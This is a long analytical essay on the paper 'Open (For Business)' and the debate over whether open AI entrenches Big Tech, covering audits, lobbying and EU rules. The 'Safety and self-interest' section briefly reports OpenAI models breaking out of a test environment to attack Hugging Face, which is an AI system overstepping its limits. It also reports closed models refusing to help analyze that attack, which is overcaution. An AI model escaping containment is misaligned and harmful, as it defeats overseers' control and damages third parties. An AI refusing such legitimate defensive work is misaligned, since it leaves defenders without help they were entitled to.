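# 'Open (For Business)': the argument that open AI entrenches Big Tech, and the evidence for and against it

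## What the paper argues and how it takes AI systems apart

'Open' artificial intelligence is a loose term for AI systems whose makers publish some of the parts, most often the trained model, so that others can download and use them. Many supporters expect this to loosen the largest technology companies' hold on AI. Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) argued in *Open (For Business)* that openness alone cannot do this, and that some of those companies use the language of openness to strengthen their position. They posted the paper on the online research repository SSRN in August 2023, then reworked the argument for the journal *Nature* in *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024).

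In 2023, David Gray Widder was a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, Meredith Whittaker was president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, and Sarah Myers West was managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York. They wrote "Open (For Business)" because the loudest lobbying to exempt open source AI from the European Union's AI Act came from many of the same companies that open AI was supposed to challenge.

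The word "open" comes from open source software, whose code anyone may use, study, change and share under a license that meets the Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition. Someone with the code of such a program and an ordinary computer has more or less everything the original programmer had.

To build a large AI model, developers write a program and run it over an enormous body of text, and the program adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts the text well. Those numbers are the model weights, and nobody can run the model without them. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Inference is running a trained model to produce answers. Fine-tuning is training it further for a particular task, which costs far less than training from scratch. Compute is the chips, data centers and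 software that all of this requires.

Openness can offer transparency (people can inspect a system), reusability (they can use it again) and extensibility (they can build on it). Widder and colleagues put 'open' in quotation marks and apply it to any system offered as open, even when the claim is doubtful, because doubtful claims also shape policy. They say that this implies no approval of openwashing, the practice of presenting a system as open while withholding what openness normally requires. Their term 'open' does not refer to the company OpenAI.

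### Two claims

"Open (For Business)" makes two claims that need different evidence. The insufficiency claim is that openness alone does not spread power over AI. The entrenchment claim is that openness, as large companies practice and promote it, adds to their power.

The insufficiency claim holds only if building a large model from scratch and running it for many users takes scarce resources, a handful of companies hold most of those resources, and publishing a model does not give others the means to make the next one. The claim does not require anyone to act in bad faith. Even if free models were everywhere, a few companies would still decide what those models are like. The claim was a response to optimism common at the time. Schneier and Waldo (2023), in *Big Tech Isn’t Prepared for A.I.’s Next Chapter*, had announced "an era of LLM democratization" (an LLM, or large language model, produces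 text), partly because some models had become small enough to run on a laptop.

Widder and colleagues say that maximal openness is necessary for a level playing field and deny only that it is sufficient, although a footnote adds that more than one of them doubts AI can ever be democratized. They take no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, which leaves advocates of openness with rather little to dispute. *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023), a reply from Open Future, a group that works on openness in European digital policy, accepted the argument. It concluded that any alternative to Big Tech must still be open, and that governments should also pay for public compute and set up commons of training data. Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, has since put her own view in similar terms, calling openness "the floor".

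Much more has to be true for the entrenchment claim to hold. A company that releases a model gives its rivals something they can use. For the release to add to the company's power, the company has to gain more than it loses, whether through unpaid improvements from outsiders, developers who have learned its way of working, customers for its cloud, or lighter regulation. Widder and colleagues point to all of these gains, but they do not weigh them against the losses or against what would have happened had the company kept its model to itself. Their wording is suitably careful in places, as when they write that 'open' AI "could serve to further concentrate" power. The insufficiency claim could also be true and the entrenchment claim false, if free models reduced the largest companies' power a little but not nearly enough.

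Widder and colleagues support the insufficiency claim mainly by dividing a large AI system into five components and asking how far anyone can open each one.

### Development frameworks

A development framework is a library of ready-made code for building and training models, which spares researchers from rewriting the routine parts. Nearly all frameworks are already open. The two dominant ones in 2023 were PyTorch, which Meta built for its own use and released in 2017, and TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015. Anyone could download and change either one.

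The companies kept control of the frameworks' development. When Widder and colleagues looked, three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked for Meta, and the fourth had previously worked there. Google designed TensorFlow to work easily with its TPUs, the proprietary chips used in its cloud business. Students who learn on these frameworks learn to build things that fit the sponsor's systems, and the sponsor can then absorb outside work cheaply.

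PyTorch's governance had begun to change before the paper came out. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) describes the project's move to a new foundation inside the nonprofit Linux Foundation, with a board drawn from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. PyTorch Foundation's *The Next Chapter, Together* (2026) reports 33 member organizations as of February 2026. In September 2026, Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip company Cambricon joined at the top tier, which puts them on the governing board alongside Huawei, according to The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members*.

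It is now harder to argue that Meta alone steers PyTorch. The broader point is easier to defend, since nearly every company on that list sells chips or cloud computing. The foundation also depends on such companies for its automated testing, and it called the hardware and engineering contributed by Meta, Amazon, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia "critical".

### Compute

Openness helps least with access to computing power, because a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, whereas code can be copied at almost no cost. Meta's own researchers acknowledged that this concentrates development. In *Llama 2*, their report on the open-weight model that Meta released a month before 'Open (For Business)', Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote that high computational requirements had limited the development of such models to "a few players". Training the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million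 hours on GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI work, which is equivalent to about 378 years on a single chip.

Touvron and colleagues also drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same number, which is that Meta's release of the models saves everyone else from having to spend those hours again. That is true and helps people who want to use Llama 2, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to build a rival to Meta's next model.

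Inference also needs compute, and more of it as the number of users grows. Widder and colleagues cite what they call an "armchair estimate" that running ChatGPT cost more each week than the total cost of training GPT-4, the model underneath it. This was guesswork even in 2023, because companies keep the real figures in confidential contracts. Alpaca, a model built by researchers at Stanford, is more reliable evidence. It could run on a single laptop, but the researchers still took down their public chatbot, partly because of the expense and partly because it produced false information.

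Another layer of software sits between the model and the chip. Most training in 2023 used CUDA, which Nvidia owns and which works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had released an open source alternative, Triton, but at the time it also worked only on Nvidia's chips. Widder and colleagues used Triton to show that open code can still tie its users to one company's hardware.

The Triton example has become much less convincing. AMD's *Install Triton for ROCm* explains how to run Triton on AMD's chips, and Red Hat's *Democratizing AI Accelerators and GPU Kernel Programming using Triton* (2024) describes growing contributions from Meta and others. An advocate of open source would have predicted roughly this, though the obvious beneficiary is AMD, another large chipmaker.

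Widder and colleagues allow one exception to corporate control of compute, which they see as confirming the general pattern. BigScience, a year-long international research workshop, trained its open model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a supercomputer that Hewlett Packard Enterprise built for the French government. Open Future's proposal for public compute amounts to making such cases more common.

### Data

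Developers can publish a dataset in full, and a few have. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, assembled an 825-gibibyte collection of English text called the Pile, and *The Pile* (2021) lists its 22 sources. Common Crawl, another nonprofit, publishes a new scrape of the web every month. But OpenAI and Google would not disclose even how many tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads) they used to train GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

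Raw text needs a lot of work before it can be used as training data, however. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a training corpus of 498 datasets, 1.61 terabytes in all, covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. The project used an elaborate process to decide what to include, then filtered the text by hand to remove spam and other noise. Even this unusually open project withheld some of the corpus at first, and *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) announced the release of "a large initial subset".

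Control over data is less concentrated than control over chips, since nonprofits made the best-known open datasets. Large companies have an advantage because they can add private data, as Open Future noted, and can pay to prepare the data.

Making data more open is not always an improvement. Te Hiku Media, a Māori organization, wrote its own license, which keeps data under the guardianship of the people it came from. It reasoned that most indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open source technology, so open release would mainly serve outsiders. Widder and colleagues report this sympathetically but do not argue for closed datasets, because secrecy makes it very hard to check whose work a developer has taken.

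### Labor

The labor that goes into an AI system can't be released under a license. Companies could publish information about it, such as who did the work and on what terms, but they publish very little. The work includes labeling data, moderating content, engineering, and calibration, in which workers compare samples of a model's output and further training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer.

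OpenAI hired workers in Kenya through the outsourcing firm Sama, and they had to read and view horrific material repeatedly, for low wages and without meaningful support. Workers later unionized and petitioned Kenya's National Assembly to investigate. The public knows about such conditions mostly from journalists and the workers' own organizing. Widder and colleagues observe that people who criticize a model as closed hardly ever mean that its maker hid the labor behind it.

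"Open (For Business)" mixes two arguments here, one about cost and one about exploitation. Each worker earns little, but the total is large, and Touvron and colleagues likewise say that tuning a model to human preferences can require "significant costs in compute and human annotation". That cost directly supports the insufficiency claim. The exploitation of workers is serious whether or not anyone publishes the weights, but it has no bearing on whether openness spreads power.

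### Models

Most people call a model open if its developer publishes the weights, which costs almost nothing. Developers of models with this label differ widely in what they release. Widder and colleagues compare EleutherAI's GPT-Neo with Llama 2.

| | GPT-Neo | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | EleutherAI, a nonprofit | Meta |
| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| License | MIT, a long-standing open source license | Meta's own, with limits on some users and uses |
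| Training data | The Pile, which anyone can inspect | "A new mix of publicly available online data" |

Meta nevertheless called Llama 2 open source. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* rejected the label because the license restricts commercial use for some users and a separate policy prohibits certain purposes. The Open Source Definition allows neither restriction. Meta had named seven datasets used to train the first Llama model, but for Llama 2 it disclosed little about the data beyond the phrase in the table, the total size, and an assurance that none of it came from Meta's own products.

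The paper understates how much data some open models were trained on. It gives a figure of around 1 trillion tokens for the largest, including Llama 2, but Touvron and colleagues report 2 trillion for every size of Llama 2 and 1 to 1.4 trillion for its predecessor. For BLOOM, the paper gives 200 to 300 billion tokens, while *A Survey of Large Language Models for European Languages* (2024) lists 366 billion. Widder and colleagues compare their figures with a reported 3.6 trillion for Google's PaLM 2, which makes the gap between open and closed models look about twice as wide as it was for Llama 2. Correcting the figures doesn't support the view that anyone can build such a model, since the open model closest to PaLM 2 in training data was Meta's.

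Most of the activity around 'open' AI in 2023 was fine-tuning. Schneier and Waldo pointed out that people could now customize an existing model on a mid-priced laptop in a few hours. Widder and colleagues agree, but they call the resulting products "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" and object that the original developer has already made many of the decisions. Before releasing Llama 2, Meta chose the sources of text, gave extra weight to the most factual ones, removed certain sites full of personal information, settled on a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and tested the model only in English. It also trained a 34-billion-parameter version but held it back because it hadn't had time to test its safety. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 2 can change a lot about how it behaves, but starts from all of those choices and, without the training data, cannot find out exactly what some of them were.

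This argument is a little unfair to people who never wanted to build their own AI system. Whittaker grants that a company may need to run an open model on its own machines to keep its data confidential, and Signal uses a small one on people's phones to blur faces in photographs. For these uses, it hardly matters who made the base model. The maker also can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, so those people gain real control over that model. But the maker can decline to publish the next one, and users who need something newer then have to find another supplier.

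### The Nature version

The *Nature* article, published on November 28, 2024, is seven pages long, down from 27 in the 2023 original. Its abstract keeps the five components and the three things openness can offer. It no longer mentions the company OpenAI, whose retreat from openness had its own section in the original.

In 2023 Widder and colleagues wrote that even the most open AI systems do not, on their own, "ensure" democratic access or meaningful competition. In the 2024 revision they made the much stronger claim that openness alone "does not perturb the concentration of power in AI". Openness could help competition without ensuring it, but any measurable shift of power that came from openness alone would count against the 2024 claim.

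The entrenchment claim also shifted from purpose to effect. The 2023 abstract said some companies had embraced 'open' AI "as a mechanism to entrench dominance", while the 2024 abstract describes rhetoric that people use "in ways that exacerbate rather than reduce concentration". Evidence about what executives intended could support the earlier claim, but the later one needs evidence about what happened to the market.

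The new title, with its "actually closed", is harder to defend than the abstract. UT Austin School of Information's *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025) quotes Widder as saying that even open source AI is not really open, because building it or using it at scale takes resources that a few companies hold. This does not follow on the usual definition, under which the license makes software open, whoever owns the computers. GPT-Neo is open by that definition, but anyone who wants to offer it to millions of people still has to get the chips, so "closed" in the title means something closer to "out of reach".

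## The evidence from corporate history and lobbying

To support the entrenchment claim, Widder and colleagues look in the history of open source software for cases in which a company gave software away and became more powerful as a result. Some of the largest companies were hostile to open source at first. In leaked internal memos from 1998, Microsoft executives called it a "short-term revenue and platform threat", and the company's marketers tried to convince customers that it was unreliable. Other companies worked out how to profit from it, and Widder and colleagues offer four of these as precedents for 'open' AI.

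### Four precedents

IBM used open source to weaken a competitor. According to Widder and colleagues, it invested $1 billion in the open source operating system Linux in 1999 to cut into Microsoft's market. In fact, IBM announced in December 2000 that it would spend the $1 billion the following year. The later date doesn't affect the reasoning, because IBM sold computers and services, and customers who paid nothing for an operating system had more left to spend on both. But IBM is an odd precedent for entrenchment, because Microsoft was the entrenched company.

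Google used open source to control a platform. It bought Android in 2005 and announced it as an open source operating system for phones in 2007. Free software and good tools attracted developers, their apps attracted buyers, and buyers attracted more developers. In 2022 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Apple and Google effectively had a duopoly. Android's open license had encouraged competition among apps but had not made it easier to launch a rival operating system, and users still found it hard to switch between Android and Apple's iOS.

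In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over the contracts that came with Android. Phone makers who wanted Google's app store, for example, also had to install its search app and browser. An EU court cut the fine to €4.125 billion in September 2022, and in June 2025 an adviser to the EU's highest court recommended rejecting Google's final appeal. Those contracts explain how an open system could produce a duopoly. Anyone could copy Android's code, as Amazon did for its tablets, but Google's power came largely from the app store, which was proprietary.

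In 2019 Amazon launched DocumentDB, a paid cloud service that works with programs written for MongoDB, a popular database. The company behind MongoDB had complained that cloud providers were "capturing all the value" of open source and giving nothing back. Widder and colleagues call DocumentDB a fork, which normally means a new version built from the original code. Amazon actually wrote its own software to accept the same commands, so it took over MongoDB's design and existing users more than it took volunteers' code. The case is still relevant to AI because a cloud company can charge for running an open model that somebody else paid to train.

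Meta used its PyTorch framework to absorb outside work. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in 2023 that PyTorch had been "very valuable for us". He explained that Meta could more easily fit developers' work into its own products because so many of them used PyTorch. This is good evidence of a motive, although an executive who has given something away has a strong incentive to tell shareholders that doing so helped the company.

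A leaked memo by a Google engineer made a similar point about LLaMA, the language model that Meta shared with selected researchers in early 2023. Within a week someone had posted the model on the forum 4chan, and outsiders began to improve it. The engineer called Meta "the one clear winner", because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" and could put the results into its products. But the memo, titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", also complicates the entrenchment claim, because it warned that free models were catching up with Google and OpenAI.

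Widder and colleagues picked cases in which a company benefited. Such cases prove that capture can happen but can't show how often it does. Measuring that would require listing open source projects with corporate backing, regardless of how they turned out, and counting how many led to capture. Linux would be hard to classify because it helped IBM but also gave universities, small companies and hobbyists a free operating system that now runs much of the internet. Widder and colleagues do not deny such benefits, but they approvingly quote a conclusion that a small group of companies gets most of them.

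Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, gives a less sinister account of how open source developed. He argues that the free software movement set out to give computer users freedom but ended up giving it to developers. He attributes this to changes in the world around the movement rather than to a betrayal. If he is right, companies could have gained most of the benefits without following the "clear playbook" that Widder and colleagues describe.

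### OpenAI's retreat from openness, and its partial return

OpenAI is the paper's example of openness as marketing. It launched in 2015 as a nonprofit and said it would build "value for everyone rather than for shareholders", encourage its staff to publish, and share any patents. These promises did not cover open data or access to compute, and in 2016 its co-founder Greg Brockman said it would hold some work back.

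In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because people might use it to produce deceptive or abusive text. Researchers at Brown University published a replica that August, and OpenAI released the full model in November, saying that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. Also in 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which later received an exclusive license to GPT-3. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI would not disclose the model's size, training data or training compute, citing both competition and safety.

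Widder and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Microsoft considered these models too dangerous to publish but safe enough to sell. They go too far in describing OpenAI as effectively a division of Microsoft, since it remained a separate company. After they wrote, OpenAI partly reversed course. In January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek had shaken the industry with a cheap open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source. That August it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, under a standard open source license but without the training data.

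Meta, by contrast, was becoming less open. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that it would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. Both companies now decided model by model whether to be open, which fits the paper's argument that they practice openness when it suits them. But the timing of gpt-oss suggests that a rival's free model had put pressure on OpenAI, the kind of competition that Widder and colleagues doubted openness could create.

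### Lobbying over the EU AI Act

Before the European Parliament voted on its draft of the AI Act in 2023, several groups asked for open source AI to be exempt from some of the Act's obligations. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, led the campaign with an open letter. LAION's funders included Hugging Face and Stability AI, two companies that make money from services built around open models. Most of the lobbying came from larger companies. Google predicted "a chilling effect on open collaboration in the AI ecosystem". The head of GitHub, the code-hosting site that Microsoft owns, credited open source AI with a "spring of innovation". The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Cisco, IBM and Oracle, said that the Act would discourage open source development.

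The disputed obligations included risk assessments for high-risk uses and enough documentation to trace how a system reached its decisions. LAION argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect it. Widder and colleagues generally agree, but reply that inspectors need much the same information the Act would have required.

"Open (For Business)" adds that allowing people to inspect something does not ensure that anyone is paid to do it. Its example is OpenSSL, open source code that protected about two-thirds of the world's websites while receiving roughly $2,000 a year in donations. A serious flaw in the code, called Heartbleed, went unnoticed partly because nobody had funded a proper review.

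The computer scientist Zeerak Talat objected that an exemption could hurt the small firms it was supposed to help. If the developer of a large open model is exempt, the duty to comply falls on whoever fine-tunes the model and sells the product. A startup building on GPT-Neo could look up the training data, but one building on Llama 2 would have to answer for data it had never seen. Large developers would also have a reason to want the exemption, since it would shift the duty to others. How much this matters depends on how the exemption is drafted. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 gives open models only a partial exemption and excludes the most powerful ones from it.

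Google and GitHub's warning could be true even though both had an interest in the outcome, because the Act might have burdened volunteers as well as Google. Widder and colleagues also make their theory too easy to confirm. They note that GitHub wanted exemptions for open source while OpenAI wanted the most capable models to require licenses, and conclude that Microsoft, with ties to both, would gain either way. If both positions count as evidence of self-interest, it is hard to say what position Microsoft could have taken that would count against the theory.

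### The letter of July 2026

The companies faced a different threat three years later. On July 16, 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a cheap model that came close to the best American ones, and Lawfare reported that Moonshot would publish the weights on July 27. The announcement revived plans in Washington to restrict Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several such plans from the year before. The Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese AI companies on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a license. The White House had considered making American companies that hosted Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation had blocked these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

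Twenty-five companies and other organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla, published an open letter on July 24, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), Microsoft "shepherded" the letter. The signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions", expand access to compute for startups and researchers, and pay for shared datasets and tools. They also defended distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, but accepted that companies could use it unlawfully.

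This is close to what Widder and colleagues would have predicted. Large companies were again using the language of openness to oppose regulation, and they asked for nothing that would limit their control of chips, clouds or customers. Many of them would sell the extra compute. By August 3, Microsoft's online copy of the letter (2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including all four companies from the paper's precedents. IBM and Meta had signed at the start, and Google and Amazon joined later.

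The letter is weaker evidence for the claim that openness concentrates power. Axios pointed out that a ban on Chinese models could have locked in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Forlini that these models could "apply some price pressure" (*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026). The signatories were therefore defending competition among model makers, even if Nvidia could expect to sell chips to whoever won.

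Business interests only partly predicted who would sign. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, observed on the first day that the three biggest absentees, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. Google and OpenAI signed within days, as Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and only Anthropic stayed out. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a government that decides which models companies may offer, which is plausible, but it is much easier to find an explanation after a company has signed than before.

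The letter did not persuade critics of corporate power. In *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) compared it with *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal from employees of leading AI companies for international efforts to slow development. He argued that wider use of open models and government-backed management of the most advanced ones would together leave the same companies in charge. Months before the letter, Whittaker had warned that talk of openness appeals to governments worried about their independence but gives them none. The letter's signatories made a similar appeal to Americans, promising that open weights would serve "American sovereignty and prosperity". Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that China's president, Xi Jinping, had also called for openness in AI a week before the letter.

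The signatories got much of what they wanted, though it is hard to say how much the letter contributed. Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that White House officials were already defending open-weight models that week, while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. On August 4 the White House showed AI companies a framework for voluntarily submitting their most capable closed models for testing before release. The framework excluded American open-weight models, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the government might test them later if their abilities jumped.

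*What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) describes policy on Chinese models as far from resolved. By mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*), nor had it published the framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System*).

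### Safety and self-interest

Arguments against openness can serve powerful companies too. In May 2023 OpenAI opposed "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits" for models at the level of its own, but supported them for much more capable ones. Widder and colleagues saw this as an attempt to use regulation against future challengers. In 2026 an anonymous source told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the government every three to five months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a company statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

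Amodei argued that a ban on their use by American businesses would protect AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The action against distillation would help Anthropic, given what the White House said about Moonshot, but the tests would also apply to Anthropic's models.

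Widder and colleagues asked why a published model should be more dangerous than an equally powerful one sold through a cloud contract. A good answer is that the seller of a cloud service can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of these things once the weights have been downloaded. The signatories of the July letter conceded this, but replied that defenders need capable models too. Amodei doubted that wider access to capable models would always favor the defense. In biology, for example, he said a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defenses would take years.

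Events that same month supported the signatories' position on cybersecurity. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, so keeping their weights private had not contained them. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack, commercial closed models refused to help, so it used open models on its own machines. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other leading models. That was reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weak evidence about its successors, which is why Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* joins Amodei in calling for tests of both open and closed models. Such tests could favor large companies, which can more easily afford them, and Amodei welcomed proposals to exempt startups' and universities' less capable models.

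## Audits of how open 'open' models are

An openness audit compares a developer's claims about a model with what the developer has released. The auditor divides the release into parts (the weights, training data, code, documentation, license and means of access), grades each on public evidence, and judges whether the grades justify calling the model "open". Widder and colleagues relied on one of the first such audits, which came out a month before their paper.

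### Grading a release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) had already arranged AI systems on a six-level scale from closed to open. Only the developer can use a fully closed system. In a staged release, the developer publishes the system gradually. Hosted access lets people use a model through a website or app, and API access lets their programs send requests to it. The last two levels are downloadable models and fully open systems, whose developers also publish everything else, including the training data. Solaiman, who worked at Hugging Face, pointed out that greater openness makes outside research easier but misuse harder to control.

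Most arguments about the label concern the gap between downloadable models and fully open ones. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) graded 15 alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features, rating each feature open, partly open or closed. All 15 were significantly more open than ChatGPT, but at best half shared the data used to train the model to follow instructions, and none had a peer-reviewed paper. Many small projects had built on somebody else's model and could not document its training data because they had never seen it. Some also lost track of the license terms. For example, the developer of the Falcon models advertised them as ready for commercial use, although they incorporated data from a project called Baize, which prohibited commercial use.

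Two of the three auditors, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. They graded 14 features of 40 text generators and six image generators, all described as open. They gave one point for an open feature, half a point for a partly open one and nothing for a closed one, then ranked the models by their totals. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators offered weights and little else, and some of these were barely more open than ChatGPT. Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral all ranked low.

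The auditors illustrated their method with Llama 2 and BloomZ, a version of BLOOM trained to follow instructions.

| | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | For training, fine-tuning and running the model | Only scripts for running it |
| Original training data | Documented in great detail | Described very vaguely |
| Fine-tuning data | xP3, a public collection of prompts | Over 1 million human comparisons, undisclosed |
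| Weights | Downloadable | Downloadable after a request to Meta |
| Papers | Several, some of them peer-reviewed | One preprint |
| Data sheet (a standard description of a dataset) | Yes | No |
| License | Apache 2.0 for the code; one that restricts harmful uses for the weights | Meta's own, with restrictions |

The two releases are about equally useful to someone who just wants to run a model, but BloomZ is far more useful to someone who wants to know why the model behaves as it does or to build another one. A total score hides this difference because every feature counts equally. A preprint and a model card (a short summary of how a model works and performs) add two points, the same as the original and fine-tuned weights. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse chose equal weighting for simplicity, and they accept that others might want to count training data more heavily.

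### The dispute over "data information"

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, a yes-or-no test. A system passes only if anyone may use it for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. The developer must therefore release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data ("data information") for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

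The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that developers must share any training data they can legally share. For public data, and data that others could obtain or buy, they must say where to get it. For data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough.

Critics thought this conceded too much. Schneier argued in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data "makes no sense". Kühn (2024) objected in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the public could not reproduce such systems. He accused the Open Source Initiative of compromising on the definition so that existing systems could meet it, but admitted he did not yet know whether respecting users' rights always requires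 public, freely licensed training data.

The Open Source Initiative replied that people who modify a finished model do not necessarily use its original data, and that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to the few fields where all the data is public. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic may well have trained on the same legally questionable material as the Pile, but that this is much harder to prove about a company that keeps its data secret. Developers who disclose their data therefore take a risk that secretive rivals avoid.

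The two sides have different users in mind. Someone fine-tuning a model can usually manage without the original training data, but someone looking for copied work or the source of a bias needs it. The dispute matters less to the insufficiency claim, because a would-be rival with the whole dataset would still have to pay for the training run.

Few well-known models met the definition, even though it did not require developers to publish all their data. Volunteers who tested it passed OLMo, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, along with EleutherAI's Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project. They failed Llama 2, xAI's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral. BLOOM, a model family near the top of the auditors' ranking, did not qualify as open source either, though it probably would have with a different license. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse distrust any yes-or-no test.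 In a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, they warned that such a test gives corporate lobbyists "a single pressure point".

### The EU's test

The AI Act sets a lower standard for openness. Under *Article 53*, the license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but doesn't have to publish the training code or data. *Recital 102* nevertheless credits such releases with "high levels of transparency", although a model released with nothing else would rank near the bottom of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's list.

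The Commission is stricter about licenses. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a license that omits any of the four rights does not count as open source, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. Llama 2's license alone would disqualify it. The developer also must not make money from the model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

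A developer that passes does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for obeying copyright law, because, as the European Commission's *Recital 104* explains, an open license does not necessarily reveal much about the data. Models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk get no exemption. While the Act was still in draft, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse worried that companies would claim to be open source to avoid documentation requirements. The final text limits what they can avoid, but it does not fully answer Talat's objection about startups.

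### Results in 2026

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an analysis from August of sixteen notable open releases. None came with a data recipe, the account of the training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. Confusingly, Mozilla's note on the analysis lists the ten points of the older Open Source Definition for software, which has no such requirement.

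A larger survey in the spring had produced much the same result. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) proposed a shared vocabulary for open AI, with four tiers. The top two are for open source AI, with and without fully open data. The third is for models whose weights and code come under an open source license, and the lowest is for models whose license restricts their use. RedMonk's *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* applied these tiers to 40 models that were not closed, and placed half in the third tier, half in the lowest and none in the top two.

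RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, had left out OLMo and Pythia, whose developers publish the data, code and weights, because it did not consider them competitive. Mozilla's own introduction praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing all three. Developers can evidently choose to publish everything, so "none" is true of the best-known models but not of the whole field.

The European Open Source AI Index, which Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) developed from their earlier audits, covers both kinds. Its August 2026 list has more than 100 entries. YuLan-Mini, from a Chinese university, ranks first, followed by the Swiss model Apertus, BloomZ and OLMo 3. DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Meta's Llama 4 rank much lower. Yet Meta has two entries in the top 20, a speech recognizer and a small language model called MobileLLM, more than 60 places above Llama 4. Perhaps Meta is most open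 about the models that matter least to its business, though small models are also easier to document.

### What users want from an open model

In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied people who use these models despite the missing parts. They collected 52,518 posts written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own computer. They used software to group the posts by topic, then analyzed 134 of the most discussed ones.

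Forum members knew what developers were withholding, and they argued about it. Some insisted that a model is open source only if others can rebuild it from scratch. More pragmatic members said that hardly anyone on the forum could afford to retrain a large model, so the weights were far more useful to them than the means of making new ones.

Members particularly valued control. A model on their own machine does not change without warning, and they can use it without sending private data to a company. Running a model at home can also be cheap. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens this way cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Another member had fine-tuned a model called WizardVicunaLM but could not afford to train larger versions, so others donated the computing power. Members understood that Meta gained from their work and did not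 mind as long as they gained too.

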